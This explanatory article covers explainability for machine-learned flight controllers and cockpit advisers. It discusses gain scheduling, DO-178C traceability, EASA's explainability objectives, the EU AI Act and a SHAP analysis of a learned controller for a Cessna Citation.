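# Explainable AI in autonomous aviation: transparency, trust and the limits for safety certification

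## Learned flight controllers, explanations and airworthiness approval

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to make the outputs of machine-learned models understandable to people. In aviation, such models steer aircraft, choose manoeuvres to avoid collisions, find the runway in a camera image, or advise pilots and air traffic controllers. Developers train them on data or in simulation and never write out the rules the software follows. This fits poorly with the approval process for flight software, in which regulators have for decades asked developers to account for every part of it. Explanation methods are one proposed remedy, but people in the field disagree about whether explanations are evidence of safety or only make a system more comfortable to use. Much depends on the kind of explanation and who needs it.

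### Two ways to move an elevator

The elevator is the hinged surface at the tail that pitches an aircraft's nose up or down. MathWorks' *What Is Gain Scheduling?*, a tutorial from an engineering-software company, begins with an autopilot that requests a certain pitch angle. The controller compares the request with the present angle and drives the elevator to close the gap. At one height and one speed, a linear rule can do this:

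elevator command = K₁ × (pitch error) − K₂ × (pitch rate)

The two constants are the gains. Suppose the nose is 3 degrees below the requested angle and already rising at 1 degree per second. With gains of 1.5 and 0.5 (invented for illustration), the rule gives (1.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 1), or 4 degrees of nose-up elevator.

Those gains will not work for the whole flight, because 4 degrees of elevator has far more effect in fast, dense air than in slow, thin air. Engineers handle this with gain scheduling. In their lecture slides *Gain Scheduling*, Bernhardsson and Åström describe the steps: choose variables that reflect how the aircraft's dynamics change, design a linear controller for each of several operating conditions, use the closest design or interpolate between neighbours, and check the result in simulation. Their flight example is a pitch controller with gains that vary with Mach number,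 height and airspeed. An engineer can take any gain in such a schedule, identify the flight condition it applies to, and work out the effect of doubling it.

A controller that people can read can still be unsafe. Bernhardsson and Åström describe a 1991 example by Shamma and Athans in which a controller behaves well at every fixed value of the scheduling variable, but the system becomes unstable when that variable swings back and forth quickly. Theorems guarantee good behaviour only while the variable changes slowly, and it may change too fast when an aircraft manoeuvres violently.

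A learned flight controller replaces the table of gains with a rule fitted by training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The software tries actions in a simulator or an aircraft, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. The resulting rule, called the policy, maps each situation to an action. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) defines the reward as minus the weighted squared difference between the aircraft's actual state and its target state. Training aims to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted. One neural network, the actor, holds the policy. Another, the critic, estimates how future reward varies with the aircraft's state, and the training procedure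 uses that estimate to correct the actor.

Their actor is tiny by present standards. It has a single layer of ten artificial neurons between its inputs and its output, and for one control surface it computes

elevator command = L × tanh( Σⱼ wⱼ × tanh( Σᵢ vⱼᵢ × xᵢ ) )

where the x's are the inputs (the aircraft's state and the tracking error), the v's and w's are the weights that training sets, tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, and L is the deflection limit of the surface. With three inputs this comes to forty weights. Suppose that the network, in the situation described above, also commands 4 degrees. Anyone can redo the sum by hand and get 4 degrees again. But the forty numbers, taken one by one, have no meaning of the kind that "the gain on pitch error at 250 knots" has.

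Engineers accept this because the older method also has drawbacks. Building a gain schedule takes a long time and requires a good model of the aircraft, and the finished schedule adapts poorly to damage or unplanned conditions. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen chose a type of learned controller that can train during flight without first training on the ground. Training in flight makes approval even harder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and wants different assurance methods for each.

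### How regulators approve flight software

Approval starts with the aircraft as a whole and proceeds down to its software. The engineering standards body SAE International sets out the framework for the upper levels in *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). LDRA, which makes software-testing tools, describes the sequence in its *DO-178C Technical Briefing*. Before development begins, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment to determine how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft and its occupants. The severity of that effect determines the function's development assurance level (DAL), which then passes down to the hardware and software that perform the function. The levels range from E, where failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Software with full authority over an airliner's elevator would ordinarily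 be level A, since an airliner without pitch control is likely to crash.

The level determines how much work the software developer has to do under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. For each objective, the standard lists activities that would meet it and the evidence that would show it had been met, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under the American counterpart, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), applicants should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the records that prove it.

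Many of these objectives require traceability. For example, a requirement might limit the elevator command to 10 degrees at speeds above 250 knots. A designer turns it into a detailed specification for a limiting function, a programmer writes the few lines that implement it, and a tester feeds in 300 knots with a large pitch error and checks that the output stops at 10 degrees. Every requirement must lead to code. Each piece of code must also be traceable to a requirement, because code without one may do something that nobody asked for.

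Testers then measure how much of the program their tests exercised. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that this structural coverage analysis is meant either to show that the tests written from the requirements are adequate or to supply the data for improving them. If no test reached the limiting function, a test or a requirement is missing, or the function should not be there. At level A, the tracing continues into the object code that the compiler generates.

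The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes, presents its methods as an acceptable means of compliance (an approved way of showing that a rule has been met), but not the only one. An applicant may propose another, which in principle leaves room for explanations of a trained network if the regulator finds them convincing.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

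The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies, adds and applies a curve, and a developer can trace and test its lines like any other code. But the network's behaviour lies in its weights, and the chain cannot link a requirement to any particular weight. In the forty-weight controller, no single weight holds the 10-degree limit that applies above 250 knots. If the network respects the limit, it does so through the joint effect of all its weights, and altering one of them shifts the command across much of the flight envelope. A few requirements can be built into the network's structure. The factor L, for example, guarantees that the command never exceeds a set deflection, whatever the training produced, but most requirements on how an aircraft should respond cannot be reduced to a multiplier.

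Coverage analysis is also of little use for the small network. In a conventional program, a tester can argue that one case stands for all the cases that take the same branch. The network has no branches, so a single test runs every line and uses every weight. That test achieves full coverage but shows almost nothing about how the network will respond to the next input.

Standards committees have recognised the problem for some time. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) went through the existing standards to see whether they fit machine learning. The slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft standard that followed, put the gap in two statements: humans cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model, and the low-level design that the machine produces does not trace directly to functional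 needs. (EUROCAE is the European standards body for aviation electronics.)

A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic. Given the same pitch error and pitch rate, on the same hardware and software, it will return the same output, such as 4 degrees, every time. Some writers nevertheless call neural networks non-deterministic, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) wrongly argues that a trained network breaks the assumption that the same input gives the same output. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is more careful, saying that engineers need better methods to manage uncertainties in the models. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* makes a better point when it cites an earlier European study, which found the link between requirements and implementation to be "statistical rather than deterministic".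 Training makes it likely that the network meets a requirement across the situations it was trained on, whereas a programmer who writes a limiter implements the requirement deliberately.

The first issue of the draft standard is therefore limited to models that stay fixed after training and that learned from labelled examples, and only up to level C. It treats safety largely as measured performance against thresholds and leaves out human factors. An elevator controller trained by reinforcement learning is excluded by both its training method and its assurance level. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, with a study of what reinforcement learning would require due in June 2027. European rulemaking is also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had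 yet to reply to public comments on its first proposed AI rules, which come with explainability objectives. EASA (2026) extended its accompanying concept paper to reinforcement learning only in June, and only as a draft for consultation.

According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional techniques assume "that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". The designer of a trained network cannot do so unaided. The designer's explanation of the limiter was valuable because it came with a requirement, a piece of code and a test. Explanations of a network produced by a tool may not be an adequate substitute if they lack those connections.

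### Kinds of explanation

The literature on explaining learned controllers is large and has no agreed classification. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what they explain and how. Explanations of the elevator controller differ mainly in whether people can read the model itself or need a separate method after training, and in whether they cover one command or the whole controller.

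The gain schedule is an interpretable model, meaning that its form is simple enough to read directly. An engineer can read the whole controller from its table of gains, and can use the same table to work out that the 4-degree command combined +4.5 degrees from pitch error and −0.5 from pitch rate. Researchers can also train policies that are readable from the start, such as short decision trees, sets of rules or equations. Saulières counts 54 works of this kind, and 34 that start with an opaque policy and fit a readable model to imitate it. Readability also depends on size, since a decision tree with ten thousand branches is hardly easier to follow than a neural network.

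Post hoc explanation methods are applied after training and don't change the controller. Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs. For the network's 4-degree command, it might assign +4.1 degrees to pitch error, −0.4 to pitch rate and +0.3 to sideslip. SHAP, a prominent example, divides the credit using a rule from game theory. For a vision model, a saliency map marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the nose had been only 1 degree low, the command would have been under 2 degrees. A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the complex one, either near a single flight condition or across the whole flight envelope.

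Reward decomposition falls between the two groups because developers have to build it in before training. They split the reward into parts, such as accurate tracking and smooth control, and have the software estimate the future value of each part separately. An engineer can then see, for example, that 4 degrees scored better than 3 because the expected gain in tracking outweighed the loss of smoothness.

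An analyst can build a broader picture of the policy from explanations of single commands by computing attributions for thousands of flight states and plotting them together, but the picture covers only those states. Saulières also treats explanations of action sequences as a separate category. These matter in aviation because trouble usually develops over many seconds and seldom comes from one command.

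### Faithful, plausible, trusted

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen adopt a definition that requires an explanation to be both an "accurate proxy" for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. In the same terminology, a model is transparent if people can understand it without such a proxy. An explanation can be accurate without being comprehensible, or comprehensible without being accurate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable it seems to the person receiving it.

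Suppose an attribution method attributes nearly all of the 4-degree command to pitch error. Any engineer will find this plausible, since the nose was low. The engineer can test it by setting pitch error to zero, leaving the other inputs alone and running the network again. If the command falls to about zero, the explanation has passed one check. If it stays at 3.5 degrees, something else was moving the elevator, and the explanation described what a sensible controller would have done rather than what this network did. The test needs care, because changing one input alone can produce a combination of values that would never occur in flight. Surrogate models carry a related risk. A decision tree might agree with the network in 99 out of 100 simulated states and disagree mostly near the stall, where an engineer would most want to rely on it.

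Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake, while trustworthiness is whether the system does its job reliably under the stated conditions. An explanation can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. The useful goal is calibrated trust, in which a person's reliance on the system matches its reliability in the current situation. For example, if an advisory tool is nearly always right in clear weather but often wrong near thunderstorms, a pilot with calibrated trust readily accepts its advice in clear weather and checks it near thunderstorms. A plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most harm near thunderstorms, because it gives the pilot a reason to stop checking advice that is often wrong.

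The wording of an explanation can also mislead. In its roadmap, the FAA asks developers not to describe AI as though it were a person, partly because this blurs who is responsible and partly because AI does not fail the way people do. The agency believes pilots need to understand that the system is not a colleague they can reason or negotiate with. If the explanations on a cockpit display sound like a colleague talking, they work against that understanding.

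### Who needs an explanation

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen insist on naming the audience before producing an explanation, and say their explanations are for reinforcement-learning researchers and control engineers. A designer can use an explanation for debugging. If the attributions show the elevator responding to an input that shouldn't matter, the designer can change the reward or the training conditions and retrain the controller. A rough explanation is often good enough, because the next round of simulation will show if the designer guessed wrong.

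A certifier, who assesses the design for the regulator, has no such second chance. The certifier needs good reason to believe that the controller meets its requirements throughout its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The explanation of one 4-degree command covers only one point in that range. To be useful to a certifier, an explanation would have to hold for the whole controller and include a measure of how far it departs from the network's behaviour.

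Pilots and air traffic controllers have only seconds, while doing other work, to decide whether to accept a command or advice from the system. A short explanation that exposes a bad input, such as a failed airspeed sensor, may help them more than a complete one. The operator, usually an airline, looks at whole fleets over months. It would use explanations to train crews, to write procedures for when they should switch the system off, and to notice when the system's behaviour in service drifts from what the manufacturer described.

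An accident investigator works backwards from a single event to find out why the elevator moved as it did in the seconds before impact. This requires detail that no pilot could use in flight, and it depends on what the aircraft recorded. The investigator cannot reproduce or explain the command without the network's inputs and the exact weights in use at the time. If the controller keeps learning in flight, the recorder would have to store the weights as they change.

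## The European aviation regulator's explainability requirements

EASA has made the fullest attempt so far to turn the needs of designers, certifiers, pilots and investigators into written requirements. Its main text is Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on artificial intelligence (EASA, 2024), a 283-page guide to machine learning in aviation published in March 2024. The guide is not law, but it gives an early view of what the agency expects to require, set out as numbered objectives, some with an "anticipated" means of compliance. Companies can't ignore it, because a regulator can attach special conditions to a single certification project when existing rules do not fit a new technology. In its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA said that it was already using its first two concept papers in this way. The UK Civil Aviation Authority relies on the same framework in its *UK special condition trustworthiness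 of machine learning based systems*.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want to know how the model works internally. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots or controllers, who want to know how the system reached a particular result. EASA has nineteen explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, of which nine concern development and ten concern operation.

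### AI levels and authority

How much explanation end users need depends on how much authority the software has. At level 1, people make every decision and carry it out themselves. At level 2, the system may choose and perform actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or plays no part (3B). EASA gives examples for each level and describes the explanation it expects end users to need.

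| AI level | What the system does | Example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what people perceive | Improved cockpit display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | Helps people choose | Advice on the best diversion or route | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | Performs tasks assigned in advance | Automatic configuration for the approach | Feedback on its decisions and actions |
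| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and shares tasks flexibly | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate or argue about what to do |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | Several drones under one person on the ground | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | Acts alone | Fully autonomous flight | None |

The entry for level 2B conflicts with the FAA's view that pilots should not treat such a system as a colleague they can negotiate with. EASA partly shares that concern and uses the term "situation representation" for software to avoid crediting a machine with situation awareness. Yet it also predicts that AI systems will soon become "teammates".

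The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. For now, EASA limits components that learned from labelled examples to assurance level C or below, and those that learned from unlabelled data to level D. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects to approve no AI level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects the first 3B approvals in 2050.

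A hypothetical level 1B system helps illustrate the objectives. Suppose that snow has closed an airliner's destination. Airport A is 20 minutes away and has a short, wet runway with a strong crosswind. Airport B is 35 minutes away and has a long, dry one. A neural network, trained on past diversions graded by experienced captains, scores A at 0.58 and B at 0.81, so the display recommends B. The crew makes the decision and flies the aircraft. Companies are building similar products. Ryan reports that one of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026 was FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says that the pilot still decides and that crews can trace the software's reasoning.

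### Explanations for engineers and certifiers

The company applying for approval first lists everyone, apart from the end user, who will need explanations, with their roles and expertise (EXP-01). For the diversion adviser, the list might include data scientists, the certifier, maintenance staff and accident investigators. The applicant then works out what each group needs (EXP-02). At a minimum, EASA wants explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, to help detect bias that remains after training, and to support the case that the system has no unintended behaviours. The adviser could easily have such a bias if the captains who graded past diversions worked for an airline with a maintenance base at B, because the network may have learned to favour B in almost any weather.

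Next, the applicant chooses and documents its explanation methods for the model as a whole, for single outputs, or for both (EXP-03). EASA takes its examples from a 2021 project with Daedalean, a company that worked on camera-based landing guidance. They include images that most strongly activate parts of the network, which help explain the whole model, as well as saliency maps and local approximations (surrogate models fitted around one situation) for explaining single outputs. EASA calls these examples illustrative because they apply mainly to networks that process images.

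Most of these methods would be no use for the adviser, whose inputs are numbers such as wind speed and fuel on board. Local approximation or feature attribution would work, but the applicant would have to choose a method and defend it. EXP-03 sets no minimum standard for how closely an explanation must match the network. EASA describes this as a key area of current research and expects best practice to emerge, which would allow it to add objectives or means of compliance.

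EXP-04 to EXP-08 concern warnings more than the reasons for a system's output. The system must indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or a quantified uncertainty (EXP-04). It must also monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06) and whether the confidence level is high enough (EXP-07). The monitoring results must be part of the recorded data (EXP-08).

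The adviser's score of 0.81 for airport B becomes a useful confidence level only once the developer has shown that about 81 per cent of recommendations with that score turn out to be right. This is hard to measure for diversions, because nobody finds out how the landing at the other airport would have gone. The developer could ask a panel of captains to judge each case, but the confidence level would then describe agreement with the panel and could carry over its biases.

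Input monitoring is more straightforward, although EASA asks applicants to monitor both the range and the distribution of the inputs. Monitoring the distribution can catch unusual combinations of ordinary values, which a range check would accept. For example, short runways and heavy fuel loads may each be common in the training data but never occur together.

The monitor also depends on how well the domain it checks against is defined. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's operation into a design domain for its learned component. If the adviser's developers omit the age of weather reports from the domain, the monitor will accept a report that is hours old.

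### Records for accident investigators

EASA covers data recording in far more detail than explanation methods. Under EXP-09, the applicant must provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the end user. An airline would use this data in its own safety management, for example to see how crews respond to the adviser. The manufacturer would use it to look for unexpected behaviour and for drift in the inputs, which might appear if an airline started flying to much colder places than the training data covered. Accident investigators would also use the data, and they are the only users who need a crash-protected recorder. EASA has in mind only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible.

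The recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. Investigators should be able to use it to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, identify unexpected behaviour, and find any point where communication between the system and the crew broke down. EASA notes that this may require recordings of voices, or images of what people did at their workstations. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps its data for long periods without power. The applicant must also supply ways to find the memory after an accident and tools to convert its data into a form people can analyse.

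Suppose the airliner lands at B and slides off a runway that has since iced over. The recording shows that the adviser used a 50-minute-old weather report and recommended B with high confidence, and that the captain accepted within four seconds. Investigators would learn a lot from this recording without using any explanation method.

Investigators would need an explanation method and the network's exact weights to find out why it scored B so highly. EASA's list of things to record includes inputs, outputs and interactions but not weights, so investigators would depend on the manufacturer's records for those. Like the certifier, they would also find it hard to judge whether the explanation was faithful.

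### Explanations for pilots and controllers

On the operational side, the applicant first decides how much explanation each output needs (EXP-10). Explanations must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12). EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. It suggests including the goal behind the advice, the weight of each factor, the context the system considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, the sources of the data, and the assumptions behind the training.

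No display could show all of that at once. For the diversion, a short message might list B's long, dry runway, the crosswind at A and the 50-minute-old weather report. The report's age is probably the most useful item, because the crew can request a newer report before committing to B. Showing the age also requires no explanation method, since conventional software can read the time on the report.

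The amount of detail should depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system (EXP-13). A pilot who is new to the adviser may want more than an experienced one, and nobody has time for a long explanation in an emergency. EASA reasons that users may accept less detail if they trust the system and want more if they do not. Trust is a more doubtful criterion than the others, because a pilot who trusts the adviser too much would then receive the least information for catching a mistake. If the goal is calibrated trust, there is a case for giving more detail, or at least a more prominent warning, when the crew has become used to accepting advice and the conditions are unusual.

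Where the system allows it, users should be able to adjust the level of detail (EXP-14). The applicant must decide when explanations appear (EXP-15), and users should be able to get an explanation or more detail on request (EXP-16). EASA wants crews to have information before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. For example, the crew would need to know before a system lowered the undercarriage, because the extra drag changes the aircraft's performance. When a situation is too urgent for an explanation to help, the explanation can come afterwards.

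EASA also counts what people learn in training as "latent explainability". A pilot who knows roughly how the adviser works can come up with a reason for its advice without reading anything on the display. This is realistic because pilots already do it with autopilots, but the pilot's reason may be wrong, and nobody will have checked it. The agency does ask that training and instructions include procedures for when the monitors report low confidence or inputs outside the design domain (EXP-18). Users must also receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action (EXP-19).

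### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation could meet all these operational objectives and still be false. Suppose the display shows the crosswind at A as the reason for choosing B, but the network's choice actually depends on the maintenance base. The message is clear, relevant, short and prompt, and pilots in a simulator would probably rate it highly. An engineer could find the error by rerunning the network with no crosswind at A, but a crew in flight could not.

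EXP-17 should prevent this. EASA asks the applicant to ensure that the explanation for each output relevant to the task is valid, but does not define validity, offer a measure of it or give an anticipated means of compliance. Several other objectives also lack a means of compliance, including the one on input monitoring. But an engineer can see roughly how to check that a wind speed is within range, while no agreed test exists for the faithfulness of an explanation. The gap matters more because EASA lets applicants use the methods they chose under EXP-03 to produce explanations for the cockpit, so a pilot may read explanations from a method that never had to meet a standard of accuracy.

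Relevance poses a smaller problem. The anticipated means of compliance for EXP-12 repeats the objective almost word for word, then lists what an explanation might contain. An applicant could test relevance properly by giving pilots good and bad recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how often they reject the bad ones. EASA does not ask for such an experiment under EXP-12, so an applicant might show only that pilots understood and liked the explanations.

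EASA relies mainly on learning assurance to establish safety, and does not expect explanations to do so by themselves. Learning assurance is its term for planned evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model are adequate. EASA writes that without the confidence this evidence provides, "AI explainability is impractical". This makes sense for a certifier, because a good explanation of one recommendation is little evidence about the next.

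"Impractical" is too strong for developers, who use explanations to debug models that nobody has assured yet. This debugging includes finding leftover bias, one of the purposes in EXP-02. EASA seems to accept this when it says that explanation methods will support learning assurance, and concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex neural network transparent enough.

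EASA is similarly cautious about trust. It lists explanation as one contributor alongside the user's experience and training, the maturity of the system, the predictability of its decisions, and the quality of the interaction. It also notes that some explanations will not increase trust, such as a warning that the system has malfunctioned. In this passage, EASA writes mostly about building or increasing trust. But a warning that makes a crew stop relying on a faulty system has worked as it should, and would count as a success under a scheme aimed at calibrated trust.

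Under EASA's definitions, level 3B has no end user and therefore no need for operational explainability, so the software with the most authority would provide the fewest explanations during flight. A crew might notice that the adviser had used an old weather report, whereas an autonomous aircraft would divert to B without that check. EASA expects the development objectives to apply at every level, so certifiers and investigators would still get explanations before approval or after an accident, but neither group could intervene during the flight. An air traffic controller who saw the aircraft turn towards B might also want to know why, but a controller is not that system's end user.

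### From guidance to rules

EASA took its first step towards regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. According to Ryan, its general standards cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people, and public comments closed in March 2026.

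EASA told Halldale that operational explainability is a key part of ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. It also said that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and does not permit them to learn during operation. Manufacturers would have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled change process. This would rule out flight controllers that keep training in the air. It would also make accidents easier to investigate, because the weights in use at the time would be those of a documented version.

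The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules that hold AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including the diversion adviser, however well they performed in tests. EASA has been more permissive since Issue 2, in which it accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the black box and asks applicants to address the remaining risk. For the adviser, this could mean adding a conventional program that blocks recommendations of airports the aircraft lacks the fuel to reach. Engineers could trace and test that program in the usual way, but it would not prevent a poor choice between two reachable airports.

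EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit knowledge and logic. EASA accepted comments until 12 August and described the document as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. In early December, EASA's consultation page still listed it as a proposed issue.

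The proposed issue keeps the division between development and operational explainability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the issue's opening chapters. The main change for explainability may be how the issue handles the broken chain between requirements and code. EASA treats the design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace the recommendation of B to a written rule, but they can show that the system made it under conditions it was designed for. This is weaker evidence, because a network can be wrong inside its design domain. It also increases reliance on a domain that developers already find hard to define.

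Proposed Issue 03 also addresses the lack of an end user at level 3B. According to mefby, EASA introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. Under the definition in Issue 2, only a human can receive an explanation, so data passed from one program to another would not count as one. The oversight system would probably depend on confidence levels and design-domain alerts, which it could process more easily than reasons.

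EASA may also be using "explainability" more loosely. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) groups it with transparency and describes both as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The definition in Issue 2 referred to how the system produces its results. A good manual could satisfy the newer description without covering how the network arrived at B. However, the paper is a short overview for other regulators and may not signal a change of policy. It also adds a level 0 to the scale, for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting with an end user or feeding into decisions.

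### The EU AI Act

The proposed rules are partly a response to the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article prescribes an explanation method or a test of whether explanations are true.

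These articles do not apply directly to aircraft. The Act leaves products under EU aviation law largely to that law, but Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements, which include Articles 13 and 14. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, includes a slide comparing EASA's ethics objectives with the Act. Notes on the slide indicate that EASA planned to move material on interaction with AI to explainability and material on over-reliance to human factors.

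The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Even then, the Act will not by itself require the maker of a diversion adviser to explain anything to a pilot, because that duty has to come from aviation rules.

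EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 to apply its general standards to each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on pilot medicals, controller licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone traffic, among others. In September, Ryan said the proposal was still to come. Until the rules are in place, an applicant with a diversion adviser would have to agree the explanation requirements with EASA through special conditions, including what counts as a valid explanation under EXP-17.

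## Explaining a learned flight controller for a business jet

EASA's EXP-17 requires valid explanations but doesn't say how to test their validity. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried one test on a learned flight controller for a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet. They explained the controller with SHAP, built a simpler controller from the explanation, and checked whether the two moved the elevator in the same way. Van Zijl's master's thesis, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), did this for ordinary flight. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen then did it for flight close to the stall, where they found that their first explanations were wrong.

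### A controller that learns in flight

The controller uses a method known as incremental dual heuristic programming. Besides its actor (the policy) and critic (the estimator of future reward), it has a simple running model of the aircraft:

next change in state ≈ F × (last change in state) + G × (last change in controls)

F describes how the aircraft's motion changes without control input, and G describes how strongly each control surface affects that motion. The software re-estimates both 50 times a second from recent measurements, so it needs no aerodynamic model beforehand. It then combines G with the critic's estimate to determine which way the elevator should have moved, and adjusts the actor's weights accordingly. For example, if the nose is rising too slowly and G indicates that more up-elevator would raise the pitch rate, the update makes the actor command slightly more up-elevator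 the next time this happens.

One network moves the elevator. A second moves the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the rudder, which yaws it. Conventional autopilot loops turn a desired height or bank angle into a requested pitch or roll rate, and the networks move the control surfaces to match that rate. In van Zijl's study, the elevator network has ten tanh neurons and four inputs: pitch rate, pitch angle, tracking error (actual minus requested pitch rate) and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

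Van Zijl trained the elevator network for 60 seconds on a requested pitch rate that swung up and down by 5 degrees per second. The network was tracking the requested rate steadily after about 15 seconds. The simulated aircraft then flew for 270 seconds through a climb, a descent and several turns, and both networks kept learning throughout. The simulation had an automatic throttle and assumed perfect sensors.

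### How SHAP divides the credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule behind SHAP in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the first has no majority, the second always creates one, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in seats.

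In general, a player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which players could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

In this formula, n is the number of players, C is a group of |C| players that does not include player i, and v(C) is what the group achieves. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orderings of the players in which exactly the members of C come before i, since those members can be arranged in |C|! ways and the players after i in (n − |C| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining C.

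Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole payoff, players who always add the same amount must receive the same share, and a player who never adds anything must receive zero. The fourth condition, linearity, is that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of their shares in the two games.

SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the command as the payoff. A network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background data, a sample of recorded flight states, and averages the resulting commands. This gives an additive account of any command:

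command = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The baseline φ₀ is the average command over the background data. Each other term is one input's share of the difference between that average and the current command.

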